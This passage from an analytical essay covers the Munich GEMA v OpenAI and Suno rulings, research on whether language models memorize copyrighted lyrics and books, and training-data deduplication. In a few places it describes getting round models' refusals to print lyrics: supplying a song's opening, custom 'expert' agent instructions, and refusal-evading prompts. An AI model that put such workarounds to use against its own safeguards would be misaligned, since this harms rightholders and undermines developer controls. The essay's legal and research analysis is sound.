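Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest parallel to GEMA's test in *Beyond English*. They asked seven models for the lyrics of popular songs in English, French, Chinese and Korean. Their prompt was "What are the lyrics of the song [TITLE] by [SINGER]?", followed by an instruction to answer in the song's language. GEMA's first question was the same except for the singer's name and the instruction. They chose the songs, including 50 English ones, from charts on platforms such as Apple Music, and set the temperature to 0.

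They set no threshold for a match. Instead, they gave each answer a ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has m tokens, then

precision P = m / length of the answer

recall R = m / length of the original lyric

score = 2PR / (P + R)

An identical text scores 1. A refusal scores up to about 0.1, because any two texts share a few common words. Suppose a lyric has 200 tokens and a chatbot gives an exact 40-token chorus followed by 60 invented tokens. P is 0.4 and R is 0.2, so the score is only 0.27, although the Munich court found this kind of answer infringing for "36 Grad". A model with a low average score can therefore still have reproduced some choruses exactly.

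The table gives the refusal rate and the average score for songs requested in their own language.

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%; 0.06 | 100%; 0.08 | 100%; 0.08 | 100%; 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94%; 0.08 | 90%; 0.11 | 28%; 0.10 | 22%; 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100%; 0.11 | 100%; 0.11 | 100%; 0.07 | 96%; 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 16%; 0.56 | 0%; 0.32 | 0%; 0.43 | 0%; 0.27 |
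| Llama 3 70B | 0%; 0.51 | 40%; 0.16 | 22%; 0.11 | 0%; 0.24 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0%; 0.28 | 0%; 0.16 | 2%; 0.06 | 2%; 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 2%; 0.23 | 0%; 0.15 | 0%; 0.06 | 0%; 0.20 |

Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 70B reproduced a large part of the typical English hit, but they also added invented lines. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the lines that were not in the original song, and checked 100 of its results against human judgments. In the English songs, 23% of Gemini's lines and 27% of Llama's were invented. In the French songs, the figures were 41% and 76%. The mixture of real and invented lines in GEMA's screenshots was therefore quite ordinary.

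Gemini's French results are probably the best available guide to German songs, since both languages are common on the web but much less so than English. Its average score was 0.32, but its best was 0.92, so it reproduced at least one song almost completely and others hardly at all. ChatGPT's output for GEMA's nine songs, from four short lines to large parts of a lyric, would fit within that range.

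### GPT-4o's refusals

In *SHIELD*, an earlier paper, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify. They asked each model to "provide the lyrics" of each song, and separately gave it the song's first 50 words with no question. They too used ROUGE-L without a threshold.

| Model | Asked for the song: refused; average; best | Given the opening: refused; average; best |
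|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%; 0.05; 0.11 | 17%; 0.08; 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95%; 0.05; 0.14 | 1%; 0.11; 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100%; 0.10; 0.19 | 74%; 0.10; 0.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2%; 0.21; 0.92 | 3%; 0.09; 0.30 |
| Gemini Pro | 2%; 0.18; 0.61 | 7%; 0.07; 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6%; 0.21; 0.73 | 0%; 0.21; 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1%; 0.19; 0.47 | 1%; 0.18; 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 1%; 0.18; 0.57 | 1%; 0.12; 0.70 |

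GPT-3.5 Turbo refused nearly every direct request, but it continued almost every song when given the opening, and its best score rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Some of that increase may come from answers that repeated the prompt. Still, a refusal is poor evidence that a model has not memorized a song. The Claude models also refused most requests for lyrics. US music publishers had sued their developer, Anthropic, over lyrics in Concord v Anthropic.

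GPT-4o refused every direct request in both tests, including in all 16 combinations of four song languages and four prompt languages that Chen and colleagues tried. GEMA's lawyers nevertheless obtained lyrics from model 4o, in chats that had probably taken place by the end of 2024. *SHIELD* appeared in June 2024 and *Beyond English* in March 2025.

The "expert" instructions in their custom agents are a plausible explanation, since Chen and colleagues told the models only to be a helpful assistant. Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how often a model refuses. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo in English for Chinese songs, it refused 98% of the requests, but only 20% when they added an instruction to answer in Chinese.

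There are other possible explanations. The researchers used OpenAI's programming interface instead of ChatGPT, and GPT-4o may have treated German songs differently.

OpenAI's complaint that the agents steered the model away from neutral behavior therefore deserves more attention than the court gave it, at least for 4o. The complaint is relevant to how easily an ordinary user could have obtained the lyrics, but not to whether the model had memorized them.

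### Poems

Poems that are out of copyright make it easier to see what a model has memorized, because developers have no copyright reason to make it refuse. Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested 100 popular English poems of this kind. GPT-4o refused only 1.5% of these prompts and scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.06 for the songs with the same two kinds of prompt. It could evidently memorize verse well, and its lower score for the songs is partly due to refusals, but the poems may also have appeared more often in its training data.

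D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, tested four models on 240 English-language poems by 60 poets, both famous and less known. They gave each model the title and poet, the first line and poet, or only the first line. They counted a poem as memorized if turning the answer into the original took character edits equal to at most 30% of the poem's length. This threshold allows for differences in punctuation and between editions, but an answer with an exact chorus and an invented verse would normally fail.

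| Model | Title and poet | First line and poet | First line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 71 | 72 | 26 |
| PaLM | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Pythia 12B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT's best result was 72 of 240 poems, or 30%. Pythia and GPT-2 scored zero, but they could still have memorized some of the poems, because neither model had been trained to answer questions and a poem counted only if the model reproduced most of it.

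The best predictor of whether ChatGPT could reproduce a poem was whether the poet appeared in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard textbook. The length of the poet's Wikipedia article was a weaker predictor. Poems by anthologized poets are probably copied onto more websites, so this result is consistent with the experiments on repetition, although D'Souza and Mimno did not count copies.

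They also found that ChatGPT reproduced some poems every time, some about half the time and others rarely. On one day in July 2023, it refused on copyright grounds to give a poem by Sylvia Plath, then gave it when asked the same question again. Testing each song in a single chat, as in GEMA's exhibit K 2, can therefore miss a memorized text or make a rare reproduction look typical.

Short texts vary in the same way. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models by giving them the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest word for word. All nine completed one widely circulated riddle almost exactly, and six completed another. Tests of verse now also cover languages other than English. *GhazalBench* (2026), for example, includes classical Persian poems alongside Shakespeare's sonnets.

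### The 160-character threshold

In *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), Mueller, Görge and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, counted only matches longer than 160 characters, about two lines of ordinary print. They took this threshold from German law.

The number comes from the German Copyright Service Provider Act, which regulates platforms where users upload content. EU law requires these platforms to let users rely on copyright exceptions, such as those for quotation and pastiche. The German act therefore presumes, under further conditions, that an upload containing up to 160 characters of someone else's text falls under one of these exceptions. Mueller and colleagues reasoned that the presumption would not cover a longer match, so they treated it as a probable infringement.

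The threshold did not apply to GEMA's case because the act covers content that users upload to a platform, whereas ChatGPT generated its answers itself. The presumption also does not generally permit copying short passages. Mueller and colleagues point out that European copyright law sets no minimum length and protects even a short extract if it is original in itself. The Munich court therefore asked whether the matching passages were original and recognizable.

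The 15 matching words of "Männer" and the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" each come to fewer than 160 characters, so Mueller and colleagues would not have counted either as a probable infringement, but the court held that both were infringements.

Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that chance matches in newspaper articles were no longer than about 100 characters, so a match above the 160-character threshold is good evidence of memorization. The passage from "Männer" is about 110 characters long, only slightly longer than those chance matches. The chorus of "36 Grad" is somewhat less likely to be a chance match.

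The researchers tested seven models on 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books, all in English. Typical prompts asked for a first chapter or for the passage that introduces a character. A minority tried to get round refusals, so the results don't describe simple questions alone. The matching method allowed single words to differ if the two words before them were correct, and this found 52.5% more matches than an exact comparison. For each model, the researchers calculated

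reproduction per book = (total characters in matches over 160) / (number of books)

with the matches pooled over all prompts. They then divided the result for copyrighted books by the result for public-domain books. A low ratio suggests that the model can reproduce books but does so less when they are protected.

| Model | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 774.5 | 33,034.1 | 0.023 |
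| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.5 | 2,716.0 | 0.023 |
| Llama 2 70B | 697.2 | 1,898.7 | 0.367 |
| Vicuna 13B | 521.7 | 3,446.8 | 0.151 |
| Luminous 70B | 6.2 | 217.8 | 0.028 |
| Alpaca 7B | 3.6 | 158.5 | 0.022 |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 0.3 | 0.0 | Undefined |

The researchers also classified a sample of answers by hand. When they asked GPT-4 about copyrighted books, 7.3% of its answers contained a match over 160 characters and 73.3% were refusals that cited copyright. When they asked about public-domain books, 59.1% of its answers contained such a match and 17.6% wrongly cited copyright.

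Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the model's reproduction of copyrighted books fell from 3,324 to 775 characters per book, while its reproduction of public-domain books rose from 23,198 to 33,034. OpenAI had probably made the model more likely to refuse, because a general loss of memorized text would have reduced both figures. Test results can therefore depend heavily on the date of the test, which the Munich court does not give for GEMA's chats.

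### Books and newspaper articles

In 2023, Karamolegkou and colleagues published one of the first studies of copyrighted books in chatbots. They found that larger models reproduced more text and that models reproduced popular books more than others. According to Mueller and colleagues, the study used a 50-word threshold that came from common practice and had no basis in European law.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues later tested models whose parameters anyone can download. They found that even the largest had not memorized most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel.

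*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that this model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel, with a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, because the model used American spelling and the researchers compared its output with a British edition. Memorization can thus extend far beyond a chorus, but a result for such a well-known children's book is weak evidence about an average novel.

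Commercial chatbots also differ in how much text can be extracted from them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered nearly all of some famous books from one chatbot, but only a small part of the first *Harry Potter* novel from GPT-4.1.

Models had also memorized the articles named in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit better than the newspaper's other articles, so a memorization rate estimated from the articles in the lawsuit would be too high for the whole archive.

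### Nine chosen songs and a random sample

The same problem arises if GEMA's nine songs are treated as evidence about its repertoire. Its second AI case, against the music generator Suno, also concerned famous works. *KI-Urteil* lists six, including "Daddy Cool", "Mambo No. 5" and "Atemlos", which was also in the OpenAI case. It makes sense for a claimant to choose well-known songs, because it needs clear infringements and doesn't have to present a typical selection.

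Summaries of the case can make the evidence seem broader than it is. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), from the Swiss collecting society for music, says ChatGPT could output the complete lyrics of well-known songs and gives as its example "Männer", for which the court identified only four matching lines. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) is more careful and warns against generalizing either Munich judgment to every model or every use in training.

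Suppose that GEMA's repertoire contained 10,000 songs with lyrics and a model had memorized 1% of them. GEMA would need to find only nine of those 100 songs. It could also find nine if the model had memorized 90% of the repertoire, so nine successes with chosen songs don't show whether the share is 1% or 90%.

Nine successes with randomly drawn songs would be much stronger evidence. If a model can reproduce a share s of the repertoire, the probability that it can reproduce all nine is about s⁹. For s = 72%, this is about 5%, so a share below 72% would be hard to reconcile with the result.

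The selection can also make memorization look rarer than it is. Haviv and colleagues cite the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who notes that extraction studies give lower bounds, not average behavior. As with the invented verses, a song that ChatGPT fails to reproduce may still be memorized. GEMA's examples therefore set no maximum for the share of its repertoire that is memorized, and no minimum beyond the few songs themselves.

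A random sample would provide an estimate with a known margin of error. If a share p of n sampled songs is reproduced, the 95% margin is approximately

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a test of 1,000 songs finds that the chatbot reproduced 5% of them, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. If it finds none, the true share of songs whose reproduction such a test can detect is very probably below 0.3%.

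GEMA could easily draw such a sample because it has a list of its repertoire. It would have to leave out instrumental works, ask the same question several times for each song, and record refusals separately from wrong lyrics. Famous songs are rare in a large catalogue, so GEMA should also sample them separately from obscure ones and then weight the results. The following figures are invented to show why the weighting matters.

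| Group | Share of songs | Share of plays | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1% | 60% | 80% |
| Moderately known songs | 9% | 30% | 20% |
| Little-known songs | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |

In this example, the model has memorized about 3% of the songs (1% × 80% + 9% × 20% + 90% × 0.5%), but these songs account for about 54% of all plays if memorized songs are played as often as others in their group. OpenAI and GEMA could therefore both be accurate if OpenAI called memorization rare and GEMA said that it affects most of what people listen to.

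GEMA did not need a sample of lyrics to obtain an injunction for nine named songs. But a sample would have helped it argue that an injunction was proportionate because memorization affects at least 1% of the training data, and would help it negotiate a licence for its whole repertoire. OpenAI could make the results more informative by disclosing which sampled lyrics were in its training data and how many copies of each it contained.

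## Whether a model that has memorized a lyric contains a copy

OpenAI accepted that training on the nine lyrics had helped to shape its models' parameters, but denied that the models contained copies. It told LG München I that in every earlier technology an identifiable set of data embodied the work, even if that data was scattered in fragments. OpenAI argued that a language model has no such set, because no parameter or group of parameters represents a single text. Researchers have tested the factual part of this claim by searching networks for the parameters responsible for memorized passages.

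### Where a memorized passage sits

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) examined a small GPT-Neo model that could recite paragraphs from its training data. Many layers and components contributed to the recitation, but memorized paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did. Gradients measure how strongly each parameter affects the model's prediction error. One attention head, a component that weighs the influence of other tokens, seemed especially involved and focused mainly on rare words. Changing a few distinctive words early in the prompt often disrupted the recitation of the whole paragraph.

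Parameters that matter for one passage may matter for others too. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested five methods of finding the parameters that matter for a given text. They wrote new information into a few known parameters and checked whether each method could find it. They also switched off the neurons each method picked out and measured how much of a memorized text the model lost. All five methods worked to some extent, but even the best picked out neurons that were not specific to a single text.

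Recitation also draws on the model's general language abilities, as Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) partly separated memorized text as a whole from a model's other abilities. Removing certain components of the parameters greatly reduced recitation and left logical reasoning largely intact, but it damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts.

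OpenAI is therefore right that nobody can find "Atemlos" in a model the way you can find a file on a disk. But some parameters contribute much more than others to reciting a given passage, so OpenAI overstated its case if it meant that the text has no location at all. These experiments used far smaller models than GPT-4, and none of them looked for song lyrics.

### How much text a model can hold

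A model is much smaller than its training data, but it can still memorize some of it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much. The researchers trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The models memorized at most about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data they received. On ordinary text, models memorized until this capacity was full and then relied more on general patterns.

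The same approach gives the amount of information a model holds about one text. If M is the trained model and R is a reference model that knows the language but not the text, it is

information = Σ log₂ P_M(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) − Σ log₂ P_R(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a lyric has 300 tokens, and R gives each correct token a probability of 10% while M gives it 99%. Specifying the lyric exactly would take about 997 bits with R and only about 4 with M. M therefore holds about 990 bits of information about this lyric, or 124 bytes, which is less than many text messages. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this would fill about 280 parameters, although in practice the information is spread over far more.

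A model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it is trained on 15 trillion tokens and each takes 3.3 bits, as in the example, the training data contain about 50 trillion bits. The model has room for at most 0.06% of that, so it cannot have stored all its training data. That is still enough room for 29 million lyrics of the example's length, far more than the nine in GEMA's case.

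GEMA's figure of 1% is harder to reconcile with the capacity of such a model. A model would need about 140 billion parameters to hold 1% of the same data, and it would have to use its entire capacity to do so. Repetition makes the figure easier to reach, because a model needs to learn a text only once even if the data contain 500 copies. Outsiders don't know the size of GPT-4, so they can't use its capacity to confirm or refute GEMA's figure.

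Suno, a music-generation company that GEMA also sued, told the Munich court that its model was mathematically too small to store the training data exactly or almost exactly. LG München I (2026) called this irrelevant, because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored all of the data. The only question was whether it had recognizably memorized six songs. The court was right, since a model too small to store all its training data can still memorize six particular songs, especially famous ones with many copies in the data.

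### The ruling on reproduction

German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The underlying EU directive covers whole or partial copies, temporary or permanent, made "by any means and in any form". The Munich court therefore asked whether the models fixed the lyrics and whether people could perceive the lyrics by using the models. It did not need to know where in the models the lyrics were.

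On fixation, the court held that the lyrics were in the parameters and that the parameters were in the model. It considered it irrelevant that the parameters yield only probabilities, because copyright law does not depend on the technology. For the court, it was enough that a model trained on the lyrics can generate likely sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce them.

The court compared a memorized lyric to an MP3 file, which discards much of the sound of a recording and still counts as a copy. It answered the objection that the lyrics were broken up into parameters with a comparison to a progressive JPEG, taken from the scholars Pesch and Böhme. A progressive JPEG first stores a coarse version of the whole picture and then adds finer detail in several passes, so the information about any one spot lies in different parts of the file.

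The court also rejected the argument that a copy requires a distinct set of data. The scholars Leistner and Antoine had cited decisions of the EU Court of Justice on this point, but those decisions concern what counts as a work, not what counts as a copy. In the leading decision, the Court of Justice denied copyright protection to the taste of a spreadable cheese because taste is subjective and cannot be identified precisely. Song lyrics do not have this problem. When Suno relied on the same decisions, the Munich judges remarked that the case was about music, not the taste of cheese.

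The perceptibility requirement was easier to meet. A work is indirectly perceptible if people need a device to perceive it, as with a work stored on a memory card. Here, people needed a chatbot, a screen and a simple question to see the lyrics. The court added that the model would contain a copy even if people needed full access to its parameters to perceive them.

The court therefore did not need to decide exactly how memorization works. It made no difference whether the process was called storing, copying or learning patterns, as long as people could reproduce the lyrics from the model.

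If the model is a copy of the lyrics, so is every stored instance of it. OpenAI ran its models on servers at several sites in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany, so under the ruling each site held copies even when no user asked for a song.

The court did not say how likely a reproduction has to be for a model to contain a copy. Its remark about full access to the parameters suggests that a very low probability might be enough. But if a model needs more than 10²¹ attempts to produce a book passage, saying that it contains a copy would greatly stretch the meaning of "copy". The nine lyrics did not raise this problem, because ChatGPT produced recognizable parts of them in ordinary chats.

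### How far the comparison with compressed files holds

| | MP3 file of a song | Model that has memorized a lyric |
|---|---|---|
| Why it exists | To store the song | To predict text in general |
| What its data serve | One recording | Countless texts at once |
| What a listener or reader needs | A player | Software and a suitable prompt |
| What comes out | The same sound each time | Text that can vary and include invented lines |
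| What is lost | Mostly details people cannot hear | Sometimes a whole verse |

The comparison answers two of OpenAI's objections, since a copy can omit most of the original data, as an MP3 file does, or scatter it, as a JPEG file does. But neither file shares its data with millions of other works, which was the difference OpenAI had stressed.

A closer comparison is an archive that compresses many documents together and stores their common phrases only once, in a shared list. The archive contains every document, although no part of the shared list belongs to only one of them. A language model can serve as the shared part of such an archive. Software can restore any text exactly from the model and a code specific to that text. The code takes about −Σ log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model assigns to each successive token. In the example above, the code takes 4 bits for the memorized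 lyric and nearly 1,000 bits for a lyric unknown to the model.

This gives a test that the court's comparison lacks. If a short code restores a long text, most of the information about that text was in the model, but if the code is nearly as long as a model with only general knowledge of the language would need, the information came from the code. By this test, the words of OpenAI's 13-question puzzle came from the prompt, and nearly all of the chorus of "36 Grad" came from the model.

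An MP3 encoder removes sounds that listeners would hardly notice, whereas ChatGPT replaced the whole first verse of "36 Grad" (last row of the table). The comparison with MP3 therefore supports a finding that the model contained a copy of the chorus, but not of the whole song.

### The text and data mining exception

OpenAI's main defence was the exception for text and data mining. It argued that EU lawmakers had wanted to allow AI training, so the exception had to cover any copies that training leaves in a model. LG München I agreed with the premise but not the conclusion. It divided the life of a model into three phases:

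1. The developer collects texts and converts them into a format that machines can read.
2. The developer trains the model, which analyses the texts.
3. Users enter prompts and receive answers.

In the court's view, the exception covers the copies needed in phase 1. Copyright does not protect information such as rules of grammar, common terms and relationships between meanings, so the analysis in phase 2 needs no permission if it extracts nothing else. The preparatory copies therefore do not harm the author's ability to exploit the work, and lawmakers could allow them without requiring payment. Memorization goes beyond extracting information because the work itself ends up in the model.

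The directive's wording supported this view, since it permits copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining" and a lyric that remains in a finished model is not used for further analysis. OpenAI had weakened its position by insisting that its models were not designed to regenerate training data. The court replied that copies made by accident were not made for the purpose of mining.

The court also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors would then receive no payment for a lasting use of their work and would bear a risk that only the developers had created.

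The court went further and wrote that if the state of the art cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Read strictly, this would make the legality of training on any protected work depend on a technical guarantee that nobody can give, although most training texts leave no recognizable trace in a model. The court did not need this step to decide the case, since it had found that the nine lyrics were memorized. Under a narrower rule, the exception would fail only for works that the model has memorized.

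The ruling also made GEMA's opt-out irrelevant to the result, because an opt-out matters only where the exception would otherwise apply. The parties had argued at length about whether a notice on a website is machine-readable and whether OpenAI only had to respect robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid, but the court did not have to decide either question.

OpenAI also claimed the broader exception for research organisations, because its parent company was founded as a non-profit. The court answered that an organisation with commercial aims qualifies only if it reinvests all its profits in research or works under a public-interest mandate recognised by the state. OpenAI had not claimed to do either.

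### Who is responsible for the answers

An answer from ChatGPT creates further copies, in the memory of the user's device and in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI argued that only the user makes these copies, because the prompt determines the content and starts the process. German courts have accepted a similar argument for online radio recorders, where the customer chooses what to record.

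The court used a test from criminal law, which asks who controlled the act (*Tatherrschaft*). OpenAI had selected the training data and designed and trained the models, and its models had produced the lyrics. A user who merely asks for a song triggers the copying but does not determine the words. The court therefore did not liken OpenAI to the maker of a recorder or to an online marketplace, which is not responsible for the content of its sellers' offers.

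The result could be different if the user provokes the output, as in the puzzle, because control may then pass to the user. A user who pastes half a lyric into the chat and asks for the rest would be harder to classify. Researchers usually test for memorization in roughly this way, so their results can help prove that the model contains a copy without showing that the developer would be liable for the output.

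The court also held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, because anyone with internet access could retrieve them at any time. It treated the possibility of retrieval as enough and did not ask how often attempts succeeded. It later took a stricter view of this point in the Suno case.

### The scholarly dispute

Cooper and Grimmelmann reach the same conclusion as the Munich court about memorized texts, but under US law. The US Copyright Act defines copies as objects from which a work can be perceived or reproduced. A disc with a film on it is a copy, and so is a hard drive that holds the film in a lower resolution and a different format. Although people would ordinarily say that the drive contains the film, the law treats the drive itself as the copy because someone can get enough of the film back out of it. By the same test, a model that has memorized a text is a copy of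 that text.

They do not conclude that such a model is unlawful, since a copy may still be permitted, for example as fair use.

Haviv and colleagues object that extracting a text from a model does not prove that the model holds a copy. They would consider whether people can retrieve the work, not only whether the information exists. For example, standard software reproduces a song exactly from an MP3 file. They say an encrypted PDF is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, even though it contains the same information as the original. They also compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a disk by invasive means, and to reconstructing an image from a brain scan with software that fills in the gaps. In their view, researchers who extract text contribute prior knowledge and intent, and courts should assess the user's part in the result.

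The objection is strong against tests that supply a long opening or need thousands of attempts, but much weaker against GEMA's evidence, because ChatGPT is standard software and the "key" to the chorus of "36 Grad" was its title, which fans know. By the measure of retrievability Haviv and colleagues propose, the longer exact passages look more like an MP3 file than an encrypted file.

A person who knows "Atemlos" by heart can sing the song but is not a copy of it. A model, however, is a file that a company can duplicate, store on servers and offer to millions of users, and the reproduction right regulates this kind of use.

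Some scholars reject the technical approach altogether. Oren Bracha, whom Haviv and colleagues cite, argues that a physical copy inside a machine falls outside copyright because nobody uses it as expression. This argument works well for a text that a model only analyses, but it is harder to apply to a lyric that the model reproduces in its output.

The court's references show that German scholars were divided before the judgment. Von Welser thought it irrelevant that a model fixes a work only as probabilities. Sesing-Wagenpfeil argued that training can favor one sequence of words strongly enough to describe the protected text. Pesch and Böhme would find a copy even if only someone with full access to the parameters could perceive it, while Raue disagrees. The court attributed part of the dispute to different assumptions about the facts, which is plausible because a scholar who assumes that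 models learn only patterns would deny that they contain copies.

### GEMA v Suno

On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA on the six pieces of music in its case against Suno. The same chamber decided both cases, as the prefix 42 O in both file numbers shows, and much of the legal reasoning is identical. The judges therefore stood by their view, but the second ruling is not independent support for it.

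GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style into Suno, which generated recordings with recognizable melodies. Suno objected that these prompts were far from simple. LG München I answered that words do not determine a melody, since a composer can set the same text as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. Although the lyrics identified the song very precisely, they did not contain the music Suno generated.

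The court used memorization research more than it had in the OpenAI case. It relied on *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), which tested Suno with nonsense texts that imitate the sound and rhyme of real lyrics. Suno often produced music very close to the original. The court also acknowledged that definitions of memorization vary with the kind of model and the purpose of the study, and that some require an exact match while others accept a partial one.

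In the OpenAI case, the court had described memorization as a "complete" transfer of training data into the parameters, which the evidence in that case did not show for every song. It now explained that a model need not take in the whole text or piece, or take it in exactly. The court used "complete" to mean that the model has taken in at least some of the content and not just patterns and correlations. This definition is sensible, though it uses the word oddly, and it removes most of the conflict between the court's account and the verses ChatGPT invented in its answers.

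The number of attempts is public this time. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts in all, of which 338 concerned the six pieces.

| Piece | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

Suno called the repeated prompting provocation. The court replied that repeating a prompt changes neither the input nor the parameters, so the probabilities stay the same. It considered one output per piece enough to prove memorization. That inference is sound for a long, distinctive melody for the same reason it is sound for a long verse.

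The court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno had made the music available to the public at times of the users' choice, because a user who may need up to 176 identical prompts cannot retrieve a song at will. GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing outputs and that it had submitted only the most striking one for each piece, but it did not give the court the others. If only one of the 176 attempts for "Atemlos" had succeeded, a user who tried ten times would have had about a 5.5% chance of success.

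GEMA still won on its alternative claim, based on the more general right of communication to the public. But the court's reasoning gives OpenAI an argument for its appeal, because the earlier judgment does not state how many attempts GEMA's lawyers needed. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the court's finding elsewhere in the Suno ruling that people could make the music perceptible "without difficulty".

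Suno asked the court to appoint an expert to determine whether its model had stored or memorized the pieces. The court refused, partly because it considered reproduction a legal question and partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. But an expert could have measured how often the same prompt produced the same melody, which would have helped with the claim on which GEMA lost.

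The court rejected Suno's mining exception defence for the same reasons as before, and also because Suno had no lawful access to the recordings, having bypassed a technical barrier on YouTube to download them. Suno also relied on the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The court held that these duties do not replace permission from rightholders.

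### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court in London reached a different result on 4 November 2025, one week before the ruling against OpenAI. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claims about training and outputs during the trial, but still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the United Kingdom.

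Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain a copy of the work or have contained one at some point. The photographs had influenced Stable Diffusion's parameters during training, but the parameters had never stored them.

The two courts reached apparently contradictory conclusions on different facts. Getty did not argue that the parameters stored its photographs, so the judge did not have to decide whether a model that had memorized a particular photograph would contain a copy of it. GEMA's case rested entirely on memorization. Haviv and colleagues note that Getty got the model to generate images bearing its trademark by using prompts worded like real Getty captions, which are more specific than a song title.

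A court could accept both results by holding that a model is a copy only of the works it has memorized. The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the London judge described the parameters as the product of learned patterns, much as OpenAI did in Munich. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

### The Hungarian case at the EU Court of Justice

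The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what counts as reproduction under EU law. A Hungarian court referred the first case on generative AI, C-250/25, to it in April 2025. The press publisher Like Company had sued Google over its chatbot's summary of one of the publisher's articles. The case was still pending when the Munich court ruled against OpenAI that November.

The Hungarian court asked whether a chatbot communicates a press text to the public when part of its answer is identical to that text, and whether it matters that the chatbot only predicts the next word. It also asked whether training is reproduction, whether the mining exception would cover it, and whether the provider is responsible when a user's prompt refers to the press text or matches its wording.

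These questions overlap with the Munich case, but none directly concerns whether a finished model contains a copy. The question about training describes a model that observes patterns and learns to recognise them, which is close to OpenAI's account. An answer limited to that description could leave the status of memorized texts undecided. GEMA saw this risk and asked the Munich judges to send questions of their own, arguing in part that the Hungarian reference described the technical facts imprecisely.

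## Removing duplicates and other changes to training

A developer can avoid the dispute over copies in models if its models never memorize the lyrics, or if it has permission to copy them. GEMA told LG München I that OpenAI could have trained a model on data that it had "actually effectively" (*tatsächlich effektiv*) deduplicated, or taken licences for the content. The wording implies that GEMA thought any earlier deduplication had failed.

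Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text from the data before training. It is the obvious remedy because repetition is a major cause of memorization, but the usual software doesn't recognize all the circulating versions of a popular song as duplicates.

### Exact repeats

Comparing every passage in a large collection with every other one would take far too long, since a billion passages form about 500 quadrillion pairs. Lee and colleagues avoided this with a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

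Take the word "banana". Reading from each letter to the end gives six strings, which sort as follows.

| Position of the first letter | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

The suffix array for "banana" is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The endings "ana" and "anana" are neighbors in the sorted order and both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. Sorting always brings repeated passages together, so the software only has to compare neighbors.

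Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a collection into one sequence, built its suffix array and looked for neighboring entries that began with the same 50 or more tokens. When two documents shared such a passage, the software deleted it from one of them and kept the rest of that document. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the collection.

This method can find a lyric on two pages that otherwise have nothing in common, but a single different token ends a match. It also does not remove quotations shorter than 50 tokens. The 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" is probably below that limit, so it would stay in the training data even if hundreds of articles quoted it.

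### Near-copies

To find pages that are similar but not identical, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two pages have in common. With sequences of five words, the overlap (known as the Jaccard index) is

overlap = sequences on both pages / different sequences on the two pages together

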